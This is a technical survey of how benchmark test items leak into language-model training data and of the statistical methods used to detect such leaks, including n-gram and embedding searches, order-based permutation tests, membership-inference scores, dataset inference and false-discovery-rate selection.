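The K2-Horizon developers used a modified version of decon to scan all their training data, including pretraining data, for matches with 208 benchmarks. They removed 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. The highest rate, 0.026% of documents, was in the reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning, where each item probably has more influence than it would in pretraining. They list synthetic data generated from benchmark problems as one way test items can get into training data.

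About 87% of the removed matches had a similarity score of at least 0.95, so they were nearly exact copies. Most contamination may be verbatim, or an 8-gram search may just be better at finding near-exact copies than reworded ones. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

The developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks they report results on. This is reasonable for their own report, but someone who later tests a K2-Horizon model on one of the other 190 benchmarks could get an inflated score without knowing it.

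### Rephrased test items

Liang, Chen and colleagues studied what they call variant contamination, in which the training data contains rewritten versions of test items but no exact copies. In one of their examples, the original problem concerns 16 students in a multiple-choice competition, and the variant concerns sixteen participants in a contest. The two are recognisably the same problem, but the longest run of words they share is only four words long ("one answer in common"), so even a search for 5-grams finds nothing.

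The 2023 experiments showed that training on reworded test items can still raise scores a great deal. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write variants of problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and SuperGPQA, which covers graduate subjects. They changed the names and objects, the setting, the numbers, or the order of the story, and had GPT-4o check that each variant was still equivalent to the original. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on the variants. They report that this significantly inflated the models' accuracy on the original benchmarks, but they don't give figures for the gain.

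Some of their variants also differ more from the originals than the word "equivalent" implies. One test item gives five real numbers whose sum is 8 and whose squares add up to 16, and asks for the largest possible value of one of them, which is 16/5. The variant changes the totals to 10 and 20, which forces all five numbers to equal 2. A model that repeated the variant's answer from memory would get the test item wrong. It could benefit only by learning the method, which makes contamination much harder to distinguish from ordinary practice than it is with the competition problem.

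Developers can search by meaning instead of wording. The cybersecurity model's developers follow their 8-gram search with one based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They index the training data by its embeddings and look up each benchmark item. Such a search could find the sixteen participants. It would also tend to return questions that are only on the same topic, so someone still has to decide which are close enough to remove.

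Rephrased items are even harder to detect without the training data. Liang and colleagues tested several methods that infer exposure from a model's behaviour, and measured each by its AUC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen exposed item higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In models with one pass of full fine-tuning on the variants, a method based on perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.56.

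Their own method, DVD, has the model answer each question 50 times with some randomness. For each answer, it adds up the log-likelihoods of the 20 least probable tokens and divides by the answer's length, then measures how much this figure varies across the 50 answers. The figure should vary more if the model has seen a variant of the question, because the model will sometimes follow a memorised solution and sometimes drift away from it. DVD scored between 0.67 and 0.77 on the Qwen models and beat the other methods in all but one of those comparisons. But a method that scores 0.75 still ranks one pair of items in four the wrong way round, which is too unreliable to establish that a model saw a particular question.

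### GPQA questions in an open German model

In July 2026 the researcher Elie Bakouch found lightly rephrased questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, in the published training mixture of Soofi S. A German consortium trained Soofi S, a "sovereign" model for German and English, in Munich with government funding. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) had listed every dataset in the mixture, and how many times each was repeated, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They checked the finding against their records and confirmed it.

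The questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrases of the official training questions from 25 benchmarks. Training on such material is common, and Droste and colleagues point to similar data in Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. The developers used QA-base in the annealing phase, the last major phase of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate and use their best data. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in that phase, but the developers repeated it ten times in English and ten times in German.

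GPQA's creators published all of it as a test, in a single file, which Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, labels "train" by default. The Soofi program selected files by their labels, so it treated the test as training data. Droste and colleagues give this as the explanation, but write that checking the label was their responsibility. They then found the same error with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks.

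Bakouch needed no statistical test, because anyone could open the dataset and read the questions. The scores alone would probably not have revealed the problem. During annealing, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or by about 22 questions. It did not jump when the contaminated data came in, and the rise was in line with those on other benchmarks, such as 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The developers had watched these curves and noticed nothing. If they had released only the finished model, as most developers do, outsiders would have had even less evidence.

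The report's main chart ranks models by an index that averages five groups of results, one of which is GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, Soofi S led Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points and Olmo 3 32B by 10.1 points. A rough calculation from the report's tables suggests that GPQA Diamond accounted for about two-thirds of Soofi S's lead over Nemotron 3 Nano on the index and more than a third of its lead over Olmo 3 32B.

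It is unknown how much of that lead was inflation. Some of the 11-point rise during annealing may be real progress, since the same phase included a large amount of science and reasoning data. Repeating the phase without the leaked questions would test this directly. The phase used about a quarter of the training tokens, so at the same GPU time per token, a rerun would take roughly 60,000 GPU-hours, compared with 253,000 for the whole model.

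The evidence suggests the contamination was accidental. The same labelling error let in three benchmarks on which the developers report no scores, so they had nothing to gain from including those. A team that wanted to cheat would also have had little reason to publish the data.

Droste and colleagues responded by removing the affected items from QA-base and recalculating all models' averages without GPQA. They also say they removed GPQA Diamond from every table, but the document's tables still list it. For future models, they will check each dataset against a list of the parts its creators intended for training, and search the final mixture for n-gram overlap with their test suite. Hugging Face has a similarly specific list, *smollm3 evaluation datasets*, of benchmarks to remove from SmolLM3's training data. It gives the exact subset and column to match for GPQA Diamond.

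The first of the two Soofi checks, on where the data came from, is probably more useful here. It would have excluded GPQA before anyone paraphrased it. An n-gram search might catch a lightly rephrased question, but it could easily miss a heavier paraphrase.

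## Testing whether a model prefers the published order of a test set

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most models because developers keep it private. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) proposed a test that needs only the model. It relies on the order of items in a benchmark's file.

Many benchmarks publish their test items in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the test file has no basis for predicting that order, but a model trained on the file may have learned it. If a model assigns a higher log-likelihood to the items in their published order than in shuffled orders, that is evidence that it saw the file in training.

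Statisticians call items exchangeable if every order of them was equally likely to occur. This depends on how someone assembled the file, not on the model. A model that was not trained on the test set will still assign higher probability to some orders than to others, such as one that puts two questions about French history side by side. The argument only requires that the published order is no likelier than any other to be one of these high-probability orders.

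### The permutation test

The tester joins the items into one long text in their published order and computes its log-likelihood, then does the same for m random shuffles. If the items are exchangeable and the model is clean, the published order is in effect one more random shuffle. It is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 orders, so its chance of ranking in the top k is k/(m + 1). This gives the p-value:

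p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the published order) / (m + 1)

Suppose one of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order. Then p = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02, because with a clean model the published order would rank first or second out of 100 only 2% of the time. The added ones count the published order itself. Without them, the p-value would be zero whenever the published order outscored all 99 shuffles, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

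The smallest possible p-value with 99 shuffles is 0.01. Reaching 0.0001 takes 9,999 shuffles, and the model has to process the whole test set again for each one. This is a problem for anyone who checks many models and benchmarks, because they need very small p-values to rule out chance.

### The sharded test

To get around this limit, Oren and colleagues cut the file into r consecutive pieces, called shards. With 1,000 items and 50 shards, each shard has 20 items. The tester shuffles the items within each shard several times and computes

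s = log-likelihood of the shard in published order − average log-likelihood of its shuffles

For a clean model, s should average about zero across the shards. A one-sided t-test checks whether the average is higher than chance would explain:

t = (average of s) / (standard deviation of s / √r)

If s averages 2 across 50 shards with a standard deviation of 5, then t ≈ 2.8 and p ≈ 0.003. A gap of 2 would be unremarkable in a single shard, but an average gap of 2 over 50 shards is statistically significant.

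The sharded test is more powerful because it uses the size of each gap and not just a rank, so the number of shuffles no longer limits the p-value. Oren and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 25 shuffles per shard. The published order also only has to score above the average shuffle, whereas in the permutation test it must beat nearly all of them. Even a memorised order may not do that if the model also favours other orders, such as those that put near-duplicate items together.

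The sharded test's false positive rate is only approximately right. The proof assumes that the items are independent draws from one source, and the t-test needs a reasonable number of shards. In the experiments, 10 to 20 shards worked best for sets of 1,000 items. With more shards, each contained too few items to reveal much preference for the published order.

### Planted test sets

To validate the test, Oren and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten test sets to the data, about 20 million tokens in total, and shuffled each set beforehand so that its order was arbitrary. The table shows six of the ten.

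| Planted set | Items | Copies | p, permutation test | p, sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | too small to compute |

The other four sets had 50 or 100 copies each, and the sharded test gave p-values too small to compute for all of them. At a threshold of 0.05, both tests detected every set with ten or more copies and missed all three with one copy. The sharded test was therefore better only at stricter thresholds. With 100 shuffles, the permutation test could not give a p-value below about 0.01, and it would have needed about 50 billion shuffles to match the sharded result for MNLI.

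Oren and colleagues also planted test sets at one, two, four and seven copies. In their conference slides, they put the detection rate at around 50% for two to four copies and call detection at low copy counts a major open problem. A leak too small for this test to find could still affect a score, since Bordt and colleagues estimated that even one copy could raise accuracy on the leaked questions.

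Oren and colleagues released the models and the planted test sets. *Excess Separability* lists the models as an existing case in which randomisation makes seen and unseen items comparable.

### Results on public models

The test requires the log-likelihood of a text that the tester supplies. Anyone can compute this for a model with downloadable weights, but the interfaces to leading closed models generally do not provide it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, suggest estimating token probabilities from a model's outputs instead, but doing this for thousands of shuffled texts would be expensive.

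Oren and colleagues tested four open models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. On seven benchmarks other than MMLU, the only significant result was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with p = 0.001. That was one of 28 tests, and 28 independent tests on models that had not trained on the benchmarks would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time. The researchers call the result borderline.

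MMLU was harder to test because it consists of 57 files, some of them apparently not in arbitrary order. The test flagged 14 of the files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. Neither model could have been trained on the questions. Oren and colleagues dropped those files and combined the p-values for the other 43, which gave 0.014 for Llama 2, 0.011 for Mistral and 0.36 for Pythia. They treat these figures as only suggestive because they used test results to choose the files. The Llama 2 figure is consistent with Meta's own finding of mild MMLU contamination.

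### What the false positive guarantee covers

If the published order was chosen at random and the model does not depend on it, a tester who flags p-values of 0.05 or less will flag a clean model at most 5% of the time. For the permutation test, this bound is exact and holds for a model of any size or design.

Few detection methods have a known false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that measuring it would normally mean retraining a large model without the data in question. They prove that a ranking test avoids this problem if someone drew the published version at random from a set of alternatives, independently of the model. The permutation test is such a test, with the possible orders as the alternatives.

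The guarantee fails if the published order was not random. Many files group items by topic or source, or number them, and a capable model will predict such an order more easily even if it has never seen it. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues add in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) that exchangeability may not hold for coding and reasoning tasks.

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) reports what looks like a false alarm of this kind. The study used 10,000 shuffles to test models that answer questions about medical images. On PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, LLaVA-OneVision had p = 0.002. But BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no documented training on medical questions, had p = 0.0016. The paper attributes both results to the file's grouping of questions by source slide. The most convincing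 positive result was for Qwen2.5-VL on another benchmark, SLAKE-En, with p = 0.0005, compared with 0.31 and 0.97 for two control models.

Xu and colleagues' results on a third benchmark, OmniMedVQA, are harder to interpret. Five models had p-values below 0.003 while BLIP-2 had 1.000, so they count BLIP-2 as clean and the others as probably exposed. If the published order were arbitrary, a p-value that rounds to 1.000 would occur only about once in 2,000 tests. Either the order is not arbitrary or many shuffles tied with the published order, so BLIP-2 is a doubtful control here.

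*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) would also have benefited from a clean control. It tested seven models on seven benchmarks, flagged 45 of the 49 pairs, and concluded that contamination was nearly universal, but it reports no results for a model known to be clean. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps these questions together and repeats the passage with each one, even a clean model would assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

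Benchmark creators could remove this doubt by shuffling their items before publication and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. Some developers also plant randomised items.

Even if the published order is random, a positive result does not prove that the benchmark file itself was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on no text from the Harry Potter books. It would still assign a higher probability to the real title than to one with a different hero's name, because so many other web pages mention Harry Potter. Similarly, a model could learn a benchmark's order from a blog post that works through the questions in sequence, which would still be contamination. The test also doesn't measure how much contamination inflated the model's score or show whether it was deliberate.

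The guarantee on false positives applies to one test at a time. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports sharded tests on 14 models and four benchmarks with a threshold of 0.05, and identifies OLMo-7B as contaminated on TruthfulQA. Those 56 tests would produce about three flags on average even if no model were contaminated, so a flag at that threshold is weak evidence of contamination.

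### Contamination the test misses

A model can learn the order of items only if they appeared near one another, in that order, in its training text. According to Kuditipudi and colleagues, developers typically shuffle their training data. Shuffling whole documents does not weaken the test, because a benchmark file scraped as one document keeps its internal order. But if each item is a separate training example, as is common in post-training, shuffling destroys the order, so the test is poorly suited to detecting deliberate repetition of test items at that stage. The test is also likely to miss items scattered across many web pages, and training on rephrased items does less to make the model favour the original text in any order. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could shuffle the test set before training on it.

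Partial leaks are also hard to detect. If only ten of the 50 shards in the example had been in the training data, the average gap would fall from 2 to 0.4, and with the same standard deviation p would rise from 0.003 to about 0.29.

The test can fail even when a model has memorised nearly all the answers. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained Llama 3 8B on the MMLU test set for 36 passes. Its score rose from 64% to 98%, but the p-value was 0.34, compared with 0.33 for the original model. They did this with two models and three benchmarks, and the test detected contamination only in the two models trained on MathQA. The reason for the other failures is unclear. If training had scrambled the order of every set, the test should have missed MathQA as well.

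Yao and colleagues also trained 42 models on translated test sets, and many then scored much higher on the English originals. Llama 3 8B, for example, reached 81% on MMLU after training on a Spanish translation. The order test gave a p-value below 0.05 for only one of the 42 models, while chance alone would produce about two.

These failures weaken the conclusion Oren and colleagues drew from their mostly negative results on public models, which was that the models were unlikely to have seen most of the test sets more than two to ten times. At best, the conclusion holds only for complete copies in the published order. It also assumes that the public models would retain an order as well as the 1.4-billion-parameter model did, although some of them trained on far more text.

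Researchers still use the test to screen for contamination. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports running it on eight small models with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, using ten shards and 30 random orders. None of the results was significant after correction for multiple tests. Shihab and colleagues argue that such a result could mean either that the benchmark is clean or that the audit has little power. A tester could check the audit's power by training one of the models on the instructions and seeing whether the same test then flags it.

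### Other tests based on order

Answer options also have a published order, which stays with the question even if the items are scattered or shuffled. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) uses this order to test individual multiple-choice items. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and the method flags an item if the model gives the published order the highest probability. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes each order's score as the log-likelihood of the options in that order after the question.

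If a clean model had no systematic preference among the orders, it would favour the published one for about one item in 24, or 42 in 1,000. A much higher share would suggest exposure, but a clean model might also favour the published order because option order is often not arbitrary. Numbers tend to run from smallest to largest, and "all of the above" usually comes last. The 2024 paper has a second rule for cases where a developer may have shuffled the options before training. It flags an item if any of the 24 orders has an unusually high likelihood compared with the rest.

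Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of a developer's training data to test whether another model derives from that developer's model. Models tend to retain later training examples better, so a derived model should assign them higher likelihoods, on average, than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the data, the order is random, so the p-values are valid whatever the data contains. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, p was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The method could help to trace contamination if the original model's training data is known to contain a benchmark, but it does not look for test items itself.

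## Inferring exposure from the probability a model gives to test items

The order test works only if items appeared near one another in the training text. Membership inference scores each item separately, so a tester can also use it on items that were scattered or shuffled. Testers use several scores, and most correct for predictable text, because a model gives such text a high probability even without having seen it. Like the order test, these scores require access to token probabilities.

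### Four scores for one sentence

Suppose a test item contains the sentence "A baker sells 12 loaves of bread in an hour" and each word is one token. The table lists an invented probability for each token, given the words before it.

| | A | baker | sells | 12 | loaves | of | bread | in | an | hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
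| −log probability | 2.30 | 4.61 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The simplest score is the model's loss on the text. The definitions of loss, zlib and Min-K% here follow Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p_t

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t. For the baker sentence, the loss is 17.1/10 = 1.71. Averaging corrects for length, because a long text has a lower log-likelihood than a short one even if its tokens are equally predictable. The tester flags an item if its loss is below a chosen threshold, which produces many false positives on trite or repetitive text.

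The zlib score corrects for repetition. It divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

zlib score = loss / compressed size

If the baker sentence compresses to 50 bytes, its score is 1.71/50 = 0.034. The correction matters more for longer texts. A passage that repeats one line 20 times might have a loss of 0.2 and compress to 60 bytes, while an ordinary passage of the same length has a loss of 1.5 and compresses to 450. By loss alone, the repetitive passage looks far more like training data, but both have a zlib score of 0.0033. Since the formula divides an average by a total, longer texts tend to get lower scores, so the score works best for comparing texts of similar length.

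Min-K% corrects for predictable words within a text by leaving them out:

Min-K% = average of −log p_t over the K% of tokens with the lowest p_t

With K = 20, the score uses only "baker" and "12" and equals (4.61 + 3.91)/2 = 4.26. Any model can predict "bread" after "loaves of", so its probability is weak evidence of exposure. If training on the sentence raised the probabilities of "baker" and "12" to 0.5, the loss would fall by 0.71, to 1.00, and the Min-K% score would fall by 1.96, to 2.30. But Min-K% also varies more between sentences, so its larger fall is not necessarily easier to detect.

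A token can also have a low probability because many others would fit equally well. Plenty of numbers could follow "A baker sells", and even the likeliest might get only 2%. Min-K%++ corrects for this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position:

z_t = (log p_t − μ_t) / σ_t

Min-K%++ = average of z_t over the K% of tokens with the lowest z_t

Here μ_t and σ_t are the probability-weighted mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over every token the model could produce at that position. A high Min-K%++ score suggests exposure, but for the other three scores a low value does.

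Suppose that at the position of "12", the model gives 25 tokens, including "12", a probability of 0.02 each and 50 others 0.01 each. Then μ = −4.26, σ = 0.35 and z = +1.0. At the position of "in", suppose one other word has a probability of 0.5 and five words, including "in", have 0.10 each. Then μ = −1.50, σ = 0.80 and z = −1.0. Although "in" has five times the probability of "12", Min-K%++ ranks it as more surprising because another word was much more probable at that position.

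### Why early successes did not hold

Min-K%'s developers tested it on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages from before and after the models' training cutoff, and it reached an AUC of about 0.7, against 0.5 for guessing. The method at first seemed to work, but passages from different years also differ in topic and style. An article about a 2023 event will be harder for a model trained in 2022 to predict, and this alone could separate the two groups.

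Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested this explanation with Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The Pile's validation set was not used in training and comes from the same sources and years as the rest. When seen and unseen Wikipedia passages both came from the Pile, the AUC of Min-K% fell to about 0.5. The researchers then replaced the older, supposedly seen passages in WikiMIA with Wikipedia text from the validation set. The AUC was still 0.7, although the models had seen neither group, because Min-K% was distinguishing old text from new.

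Duan and colleagues found much the same with five scores, seven kinds of text and Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. No score had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, where the AUC reached about 0.7. On Wikipedia passages, the largest model gave AUCs of 0.516 for loss, 0.524 for zlib and 0.517 for Min-K%. The best result, 0.579, came from subtracting a second model's loss on the same text to correct for the text's general difficulty. The second model must be trained on similar but separate data, and such a model is hard to find because most developers scrape the same web.

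The results are poor partly because developers usually train on each text only about once, among billions or trillions of tokens. Detection improved as models were trained for more passes over the same data. A benchmark with many copies on the web should therefore be easier to detect than an ordinary page.

Seen and unseen texts also overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word runs in unseen Wikipedia passages also occurred in the Pile's training data. When the researchers changed a small fraction of the tokens in texts the models had seen, the altered texts scored as unseen, often more strongly than texts that really were unseen. This is a serious weakness for detecting contamination, because training on reworded test items can still raise a model's benchmark score.

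*SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs Are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field's evaluations and traced many apparent successes to differences between the texts the model had seen and those it had not. Shihab and colleagues cite Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2025), who trained classifiers on the texts alone, with no access to the model under test, and found that they did as well as membership inference or better.

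Newer test sets do not necessarily solve the problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) updates WikiMIA with a later dividing date but keeps its method of collecting passages, and acknowledges that the new version probably has the same flaw. The same mistake is easy to make with benchmarks. If a model assigns higher probability to questions from a 2021 benchmark than to questions written after its training cutoff, the difference may come from the questions' age or style.

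### Pooling weak signals across a benchmark

A score that gives almost no evidence of whether a model was trained on a single item can still be informative when combined across a thousand items. Maini and colleagues use such combined scores in dataset inference, their method for testing whether a model was trained on a whole set of texts. The tester needs a suspect set, such as a benchmark's published items, and a control set of similar items that the model cannot have seen.

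The tester splits the suspect and control sets each in half. On the first halves, the tester computes many membership scores for each item and fits a linear model that combines them to distinguish suspect items from controls. The scores are combined because no single score worked on every kind of text. The tester then applies the fitted model to the second halves and uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect items look more like training data than the controls do. Using separate halves prevents chance patterns in the fitting data from counting as evidence.

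Suppose exposure shifts the combined score by only 0.1 standard deviations. For a single item, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.53, which is close to useless. With n items in each set, the expected t-statistic is

t = 0.1 / √(2/n)

or 0.7 for n = 100 (p ≈ 0.24) and 2.2 for n = 1,000 (p ≈ 0.013). On the Pile, the method gave p-values below 0.1 for every kind of text when it compared training data with validation data. When Maini and colleagues compared two parts of the validation data with each other, all the p-values were above 0.5. They report that 1,000 texts are enough.

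Pooling also makes it easier to detect differences that have nothing to do with training. If the suspect items were just enough easier than the controls to shift the score by the same 0.1 standard deviations, the p-value would again be about 0.013. The test's reliability therefore depends on how closely the controls match the suspect items. An author who suspects a developer of training on a book might have unpublished drafts to use as controls. A benchmark's creators could hold back or plant randomly chosen items, but an outside tester usually has no such controls.

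### Reliability outside the laboratory

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference and two related methods on 25 models whose training data was at least partly known. The methods were correct in only 201 of 335 evaluations (60%).

| Method | Correct results | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | Mistakes differences between the suspect and control sets for exposure |
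| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 | Cannot generate a realistic control set from so little text |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | Gives similar scores to seen and unseen parts of the same dataset |

These totals count inconclusive results as wrong. Even so, 60% is a weak result, because a count from the paper's tables suggests that the model had not trained on the data in 220 of the 335 cases. A rule that always answered "clean" would then have been right 66% of the time.

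Dataset inference did best, especially on the Pile, where matched controls were available. It was less reliable on the open model OLMo 2. OLMo 2's post-training included the official training questions of GSM8K, which the method detected in all three sizes of the model. But it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. The control set in each case was the benchmark's own test questions, which Zarzecki and colleagues suggest differ from the training questions in difficulty or style.

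In 24 cases across the experiments, the suspect set was an official training set that the model had not used. Dataset inference wrongly flagged 14 of these. It found only 23 of the 48 real exposures, and missed the training questions of MedQA, a medical benchmark, in all seven medical models.

Post-hoc dataset inference generates a control set instead of requiring a natural one. The tester fine-tunes a language model on part of the suspect set, gives it the beginnings of the remaining texts, and has it write new endings. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated ones as controls. Generated text is rarely a perfect imitation, so the tester trains two classifiers to distinguish real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the model under test. If the scores significantly improve the classification, the tester concludes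 that the model under test was trained on the real texts.

With 2,000 texts, about the size of many benchmarks, the generated endings were too easy to recognise. The text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, which left little for the membership scores to add. On posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, the method flagged the unseen posts and cleared the seen ones for all four sizes of Pythia. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all the relevant text, the text-only AUC fell to around 0.55, and correct results on the Pile rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32. The idea is therefore sound, but benchmarks rarely contain enough text for it to work.

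CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no control set. For each item, it compares the model's average log-likelihood on the item alone with its average when another item from the same dataset comes first. An example usually helps a model predict unfamiliar data because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which the example lowers the log-likelihood. A dataset counts as contaminated if its score is above 0.8 and as uncontaminated if its score is below 0.6.

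On the Pile, CoDeC scored the training and validation data almost identically, between 0.84 and 0.98, and flagged both. This is a serious limitation for benchmarks, because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's official training questions while keeping its test questions out. The score also depends on model size. For GSM8K's training questions, it was 0.86 in the smallest OLMo 2 model, 0.56 in the next and 0.17 in the largest, although all three had trained on them. CoDeC is more useful for comparing many models on one dataset to find outliers.

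Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not fully public. Dataset inference flagged GSM8K's training questions in every family except Google's Gemma 3, and the researchers infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on those questions. The method's success with GSM8K in OLMo 2 gives this inference some support, but the method missed more than half of the known exposures overall. The researchers ran all the methods with default settings, and tuning them for each task might improve the results.

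### Invalid controls and underpowered tests

Shihab and colleagues argue that studies of such failures usually conflate two problems, invalid control sets and underpowered tests. If the control set is invalid, the suspect items differ from the controls for reasons other than training, so even a tiny p-value is not evidence of exposure. A test with too few items or too weak a signal is underpowered, so a negative result from it is not evidence that the benchmark is clean.

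To check the controls, a tester can train a classifier to distinguish them from the suspect items using the text alone. If it succeeds, the two sets are not well matched. When Shihab and colleagues took seen and unseen texts from different collections, the classifier had an AUC of about 0.95. When they split one collection at random and trained small models on one half, the AUC was close to 0.5 in most cases.

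Whether a test has enough power depends on the share of items exposed (α), the number of items tested (m) and how strongly exposure affects the score. They measure the last of these by its efficacy:

e = |average score of seen items − average score of clean items| / standard deviation of clean scores

If only a share α of the items leaked, the average score shifts by α × e standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 5%, the number of items needed for 80% power is approximately

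m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

For e = 0.5 and α = 0.2, this gives about 620 items. Halving the leaked share quadruples the number of items needed, to nearly 2,500. The table shows the smallest share of leaked items that a test could detect with 80% power, under the same approximation.

| Efficacy (e) | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Over 100% | Over 100% | 79% | 35% |
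| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

With a weak score (e = 0.10), a test of 500 items would have about 72% power even if every item had leaked, which is short of 80%. The figures also assume that the tester knows the distribution of clean scores exactly. In practice the tester estimates it from n clean controls, which reduces the effective number of items from m to 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 1,000 benchmark items and 250 controls, the effective number is 200.

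The strength of the signal depends on the form in which an item leaked. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter model on four copies each of up to 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in five runs. On a scale set by the clean model's scores, the average effect was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect. The paraphrase condition used only 138 questions, so the comparison is not exact, but the order was the same in all five runs.

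The formula for m underestimated the number of items needed when it produced a small value. The researchers tried it on 12 combinations of small models and text collections, nine of which passed their checks on the controls. In all nine, a test with the calculated number of items had less than 80% power, and in one case only 1%. They suspect that the normal approximation behind the formula is inaccurate in small samples, but did not isolate the cause.

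They recommend simulating the planned test instead. The tester takes scores from items known to be seen and items known to be clean, and mixes them in the proportion to be detected, such as 20% seen. The tester then runs the planned test on many such mixtures at each sample size, finds the smallest size that reaches 80% power, and confirms it on scores that were set aside. If no size reaches 80% power, the method gives no recommendation.

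In eight of the nine combinations, this planner produced a size that gave between 78.5% and 92% power and was typically about a third larger than the minimum needed. It produced no size for the ninth, where the formula's 22 items had given 1% power.

The planner makes negative results much easier to interpret, but someone auditing a closed model seldom has items the model is known to have seen or not seen. The experiments used models with at most 410 million parameters, and the paper leaves a planned check against the failures found by Zarzecki and colleagues for later work. Later training can also leave earlier exposure undetected.

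Even a positive result does not show how many items leaked. Shihab and colleagues derived a lower bound on the exposed share that holds for any distribution of scores, provided the controls match. With 512 test items, the bound was zero in every case. At the signal strengths they measured, certifying that 10% to 20% of items had leaked would require about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group.

### Selecting clean items with a statistical guarantee

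If a benchmark has partly leaked, a tester may want to discard the exposed items and score the model on the rest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a method for this called FTD, which they presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. It limits the false discovery rate, here the expected share of contaminated items among those it keeps as clean:

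expected value of (contaminated items kept / all items kept) ≤ α

If the tester sets α to 0.10, a selection of 300 items should contain at most about 30 contaminated ones on average, though any one selection may contain more.

FTD reverses the usual test by assuming that each item is contaminated and looking for evidence that it is clean. An item's p-value is the share of known training texts in a reference set that look at least as unfamiliar to the model as the item does, so a low value suggests that the item is clean.

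FTD does this with six scores, including loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++, and combines the p-values. It gives more weight to scores that would keep more items if used alone. A very low p-value from one score keeps the combined p-value low. For example, with two equally weighted scores, p-values of 0.01 and 0.5 combine to about 0.02.

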